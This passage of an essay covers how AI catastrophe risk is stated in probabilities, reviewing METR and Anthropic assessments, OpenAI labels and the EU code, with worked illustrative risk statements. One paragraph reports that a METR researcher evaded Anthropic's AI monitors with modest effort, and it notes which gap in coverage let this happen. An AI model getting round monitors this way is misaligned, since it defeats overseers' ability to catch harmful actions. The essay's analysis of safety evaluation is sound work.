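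METR's October review of the August misalignment assessment followed the same pattern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, described it as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Because they had no independent access to the underlying data, their agreement adds less confidence than a second investigation would.

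METR's November reviews drew on much more private information and led to a sharper disagreement. Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for how much AI speeds up AI research, and the August report also updated the threshold for automating that research. At the time, according to Benzinga, Anthropic thought that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but found it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

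METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. This is an estimate of speed, not of the probability of a catastrophe. Five days after METR published the assessment, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

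Readers can't fully check METR's estimate either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore know that METR's confidence is limited, but can't judge whether it should be lower still.

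METR states its own conclusions mostly in words. In June 2026, before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier R&D projects lasting several weeks. It added that a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. Giving a tentative judgment and explaining what would make it firmer is good practice. But under ICD 203's definition of "likely", there would still be a 20% to 45% chance that the model could automate such projects, and under the IPCC's definition the chance could be anywhere from zero to 34%.

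The same objection applies to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes. METR's June progress report concluded from this that fooling the monitors would be "very hard for current models". A reader could take "very hard" to mean that one attempt in 20 would succeed, or one in 10,000. With many thousands of AI agents at work, a rate of one in 20 could mean frequent successes, while one in 10,000 could mean hardly any.

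The best defense of the wording is that one researcher's experience can't support a probability for a different kind of attacker. But METR could still have given a wide range and rated the evidence for it as weak. A range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20 would at least have shown readers how uncertain the probability remained after the test.

### OpenAI's precautionary label and the European code

OpenAI's risk reports focus on whether a model has reached a threshold of dangerous capability, such as "High", which triggers extra safeguards. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Like Anthropic when it moved to "low", OpenAI responded to uncertainty by choosing a more cautious label. OpenAI's label was easier to interpret because the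 company stated that the evidence didn't show the threshold had been reached, and because the label had a definite consequence. But a capability label doesn't give the probability of harm once the safeguards are in place.

Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, and may do so in numbers, words or a mixture. The code's examples include a one-word score such as "moderate", a pairing such as "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. A developer could therefore satisfy this part of the code with a word that has no defined probability.

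The code deals with second-order uncertainty mostly through a *safety margin*. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a margin for uncertainty about the sources of risk, the assessment itself and the safeguards. The considerations listed in the code include tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Signatories must also describe foreseeable conditions under which their justification for going ahead would no longer hold.

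These are sensible requirements, but the code doesn't set the size of the margin. If the developer in the 1-in-10,000 case used the margins that Benjamin and colleagues derived from rockets, it would multiply its estimate by two to ten, depending on how new and rushed its technology was. Another developer could choose a margin of 10% and describe it in the same words.

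## Writing and checking a risk statement

The European code lets a developer describe a risk in words alone, so anyone writing a risk statement has to decide first whether to include a probability.

### Should the statement contain a number?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government owes people good reasons for restricting their freedom, and that nobody can supply good reasons for these numbers. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining data on thousands of small impacts with physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI progress and of how governments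 will respond to it. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that track records can show whose judgment to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better. That figure assumes the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the effect of luck would cancel out and about 100,000 would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. An organizer could therefore detect this fault by asking enough questions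 about rare events. The harder problem, as with LEAP's short-range questions, is that skill on such questions may not carry over to forecasts of extinction.

Describing a risk in words can also be ambiguous. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Alexander points out that a team calling a Mars landing by 2050 "unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%, and a space agency might plan differently for each. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only if the figure were about a thousand times lower. Nobody would have noticed this disagreement about the word "optimist" if Khan had not given a number, although Narayanan and Kapoor take it as a sign that numbers confuse people.

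A decision can imply a probability even when the risk statement leaves it out. A company that declines to spend $12 million to prevent a $100 million loss is acting as if the risk were below 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help whether the risk is high or low, and some policies do. Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. But in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they also recommend cautiously promoting open releases of AI models, while acknowledging that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. If open releases would do 99 times as much harm in that case as they do good otherwise, the recommendation makes sense only if the probability of that case is below 1%. One reader of their first essay made the general point that if the forecasts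 are unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

Their objection does hold when a number is cited as an authority without the reasoning behind it. A survey median of 5% is a poor reason to ban a technology, because opponents have no reasoning to examine. A number is still useful for comparing safeguards, locating disagreements, working out how low a risk must be before a decision changes, and following opinion over time. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger compares this last use to the surveys that have asked economists about future inflation since the 1960s. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies, and ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence.

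Anyone who states a probability in a published report should also explain how much evidence lies behind it, because readers usually can't ask. Alexander thinks a probability need not show this, since anyone who wants to know can ask, and that works in conversation.

### A statement for the 1-in-10,000 case

Every input in this statement is illustrative, including the definition of a severe incident.

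| Line | What the developer writes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Event and period | At least ten deaths or $100 million in damage caused by the system, counting all copies together, during 2027 | Illustrative choice |
| Model's figure | 1 in 10,000, from a 1-in-100 chance of a harmful attempt and a 1-in-100 chance that the monitor misses it | Illustrative inputs |
| Range from parameter uncertainty | 1 in 85,000 to 1 in 3,200, covering 90% of simulated values | Calculated from illustrative ranges |
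| Chance that the argument is unsound | 5%, not counting omitted routes | Illustrative input |
| Risk if it is unsound | 1%, with a low guess of 0.1% and a high guess of 10% | Illustrative inputs |
| Total for the routes examined | 1 in 1,700, or from about 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 200 with the low and high guesses | Calculated |
| Share of the total due to an unsound argument | 84%, or from 34% to 98% | Calculated |
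| Routes not examined | Theft of the system, sabotage by staff | Illustrative list |
| What would move the estimate | An outside review has a 4% chance of raising it to 1 in 100, and otherwise will lower it to 1 in 4,900 | Calculated, if the review catches 80% of unsound arguments and never rejects a sound one (illustrative) |

The model's figure is a mean, not a median, and so is the 1% risk given an unsound argument. A developer that considered 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally likely would have to use their mean, 3.7%, which makes the total about 1 in 510. The simulated range assumes that each input is probably within a factor of about three of its middle value and that errors in the inputs are independent. The low and high guesses only show how much the total depends on the risk given an unsound argument, so the developer shouldn't call them a 90% interval.

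The total comes from Ord and colleagues' formula. The developer can break the total down to see where to spend money. Halving the monitor's miss rate would lower the total only from 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 1,800, while halving the chance that the argument is unsound would lower it to 1 in 2,900.

A risk statement should list omitted routes on a separate line because readers may know something about them. A reader who accepts the underwriters' figure of 1 in 5,000 for theft can add it to the range. This more than doubles the low end, to about 1 in 2,900, but barely changes the high end, which becomes about 1 in 190. A developer that has such a figure should include it in the total.

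The last line has to agree with the total. Here it does, because

0.04 × 1/100 + 0.96 × 1/4,900 = about 1/1,700.

One year without a severe incident would lower the estimate by less than 1%. One severe incident would raise it to about 1 in 120, because an unsound argument would be by far the most likely explanation.

### A shorter statement for the 10% case

The researcher could write this, again with illustrative numbers:

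> I think there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control by the end of 2100. This assumes that governments and companies keep responding to danger about as well as they do now. The 10% is a judgment, and it already allows for the chance that my argument is wrong. I think there is a 50% chance that known methods can control very capable AI. I put the risk at 1% if they can and 19% if they can't, so a decisive experiment on those methods would move my estimate to one of those figures. I have not studied deliberate misuse by governments.

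This version has no simulated range because the researcher didn't multiply measured inputs. It includes the doubt about the argument in its estimate because that doubt matters much less at 10% than at 1 in 10,000. Small omitted routes such as theft also matter much less at 10%, though deliberate misuse by governments might be a much larger omission.

The assumption about how people respond matters more here than in the developer's statement, where the monitor is part of the model. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that one can sensibly estimate the risk from an asteroid if nobody tries to divert it. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. The reader's conclusion that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless goes too far, but two researchers who agree about the technology could give very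 different figures if one expects a strong response to warnings and the other expects none.

### Checking someone else's statement

A reader can begin by asking whether the number would change if its author became certain that the argument was sound. If it wouldn't, the author has left out the doubt about the argument. For example, "1 in 10,000, and we are 95% confident in our analysis" leaves the 5% doubt out of the stated probability. The opposite mistake is to count the doubt twice. If the developer publishes 1 in 1,700, which already includes this doubt, and a regulator mistakes it for the model's figure and makes the same allowance again, the regulator will get 1 in 940.

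A risk statement should include the percentage of values its range covers. The developer's range of 1 in 85,000 to 1 in 3,200 contains the middle 90% of the simulated values. If it contained only the middle half, with the same median and a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean would be about 1 in 840 instead of 1 in 10,000. Readers should also find out whether the range describes the simulated risk, disagreement between experts, or the author's guess about future revisions.

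Readers can mistake a worst case for a best estimate, especially in a headline. If the developer published only its upper limit of about 1 in 20, the headline "Company admits 1-in-20 risk" would overstate its best estimate of 1 in 1,700 by a factor of 84. An author who reports a worst case should say which models it covers and give the best estimate beside it.

Some risk statements express the author's confidence without telling the reader how likely the event is. "We have high confidence in our safeguards" is compatible with a yearly risk of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, and several of the ratings in developers' risk reports are compatible with a similarly wide range. A reader can try rewriting the statement as "the chance of this event in this period is about...". If the sentence can't be finished, the author has described the evidence without estimating the risk.

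### Testing an estimate of something that happens once

Nobody can score the 10% estimate by waiting for the catastrophe, but whoever made it can also make claims that can be tested sooner. The developer's figure depends on how often the monitor misses an attempt, which staff can measure by planting test attempts. For broader forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute spent over a year developing "conditional trees", a method for finding questions that will be resolved sooner and whose answers bear on AI risk.

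Good scores on such questions are better evidence for the steps in an argument than for its structure. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast could have been perfectly accurate and still have misled the company, because they hadn't considered that people might want that computing power in laptops and game consoles.

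The way an estimate changes over time provides another test, based on the averaging rule already used for cruxes. The probabilities of a *coherent* forecaster, one who uses all the information available at each point, follow that rule and form what mathematicians call a *martingale*. People who can predict which way their next revision will go should already have made it. Carlsmith points out that people who think AI doom unlikely should generally expect to become less worried over time, so a steady rise in worry is a warning sign.

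Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected slower progress. Forecasters who keep underestimating progress will keep revising their forecasts toward faster progress. But one burst of progress could explain many of the misses, as in the 2022 tournament.

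The size of the revisions is informative too. Measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no event as p × (1 − p), which is 0.09 for a probability of 10%, and measure *movement* by squaring each revision and adding up the squares. As *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) explains, a coherent forecaster's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The researcher's decisive experiment would move the estimate by nine percentage points either way, so

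movement = 0.09² = 0.0081

expected fall in uncertainty = 0.09 − (0.0099 + 0.1539) / 2 = 0.0081.

If a forecast starts at 10%, its expected movement, measured as the sum of its squared changes, can't exceed 0.09 over its lifetime. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) classifies a total above that level as excess volatility. A forecaster could reach 0.09 through 900 changes of one percentage point or a single jump of 30 points. The title of *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* describes the first pattern, but a commenter there questioned the assumption that beliefs move like a random walk. News about AI may well cause a few large changes instead of many small ones.

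One forecaster's record can exceed the expected total by luck, but some patterns are hard to explain that way. Suppose the researcher's estimate climbs from 5% to 15% ten times over several years, falling back to 5% in between. A coherent forecaster's estimate has at most a one-in-three chance of tripling, so the chance of ten such climbs is at most 1 in 59,000. The researcher is probably overreacting to the news or giving a fresh guess each time.

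Small fluctuations are less serious. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies these tests to AI agents, warns that noise in reported beliefs inflates the measured movement. If each of the researcher's reports has a random error of about one percentage point, 20 revisions will add about 0.004 to the movement, half as much as the decisive experiment adds. The tests also fail to catch someone who repeats "10%" every year without reading anything.

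For quantities such as the number of incidents in a year, *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) gives a way to test whether a series of forecasts is calibrated by looking only at how the forecasts were revised.

The best way to test a risk statement is to compare later revisions with the changes its author predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which four leading AI models regularly forecast catastrophes and smaller harms. In September 2026 the dashboard showed a 0.47% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2030. The models also forecast the top score on an index of AI capabilities for March 2027. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated risk rose by a factor of 1.42, to about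 0.67%. If AI reaches that score, readers can check whether the risk forecast changes as predicted, although six months of other news will also have affected it.

That factor is probably less reliable than the dashboard's ordinary forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. About a year earlier, AI models had done significantly worse on conditional questions, and the experts Alexander consulted thought AI still trailed top superforecasters on these.

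The developer's prediction is harder to test, because even an unsound argument may pass the review. A regulator could test many developers' predictions together. If 100 similar companies each predicted a 4% chance that outside reviewers would find its argument unsound, reviewers should reject about four of the arguments. If the results are independent, the chance of no rejections is under 2%, so that outcome would suggest that the reviewers are too lenient or that the companies have exaggerated their doubt.

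### Incentives to misstate doubt

People publish forecasts to attract attention and build a reputation as well as to inform decisions. Harford gives the example of Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods didn't work especially well, but who heavily advertised the forecasts that came true. Anyone who publishes risk statements should therefore publish them on dates fixed in advance and keep the old ones available.

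Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that in parts of the AI safety community, giving a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. They find the reasons people might underestimate the risk less persuasive, and don't examine them because they put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. But a skeptic can also gain standing among other skeptics by giving a very low figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules push estimates upward. On average, the logarithmic rule penalizes saying 1 in 10,000 when the truth is 1% about four times as much as saying 1% when the truth is 1 in 10,000. Someone who finds both values equally likely does best by reporting the mean of the two, about 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median may be closer to what people call a true belief. For a decision about a single event, though, the mean is the right figure, so this incentive does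 no harm.

A developer seeking permission to release a system has an incentive to understate its doubt. If the regulator's limit is 1 in 5,000, the developer in the running example fails if it puts the chance that its argument is unsound at 5%, and just passes if it puts it at 1%. Someone with no stake in the release should set that figure. After a bad test result, the incentive reverses, and the developer may argue that the evidence is too uncertain to justify a delay. This is harder to argue if the developer has already published how much such a result would raise its risk estimate.
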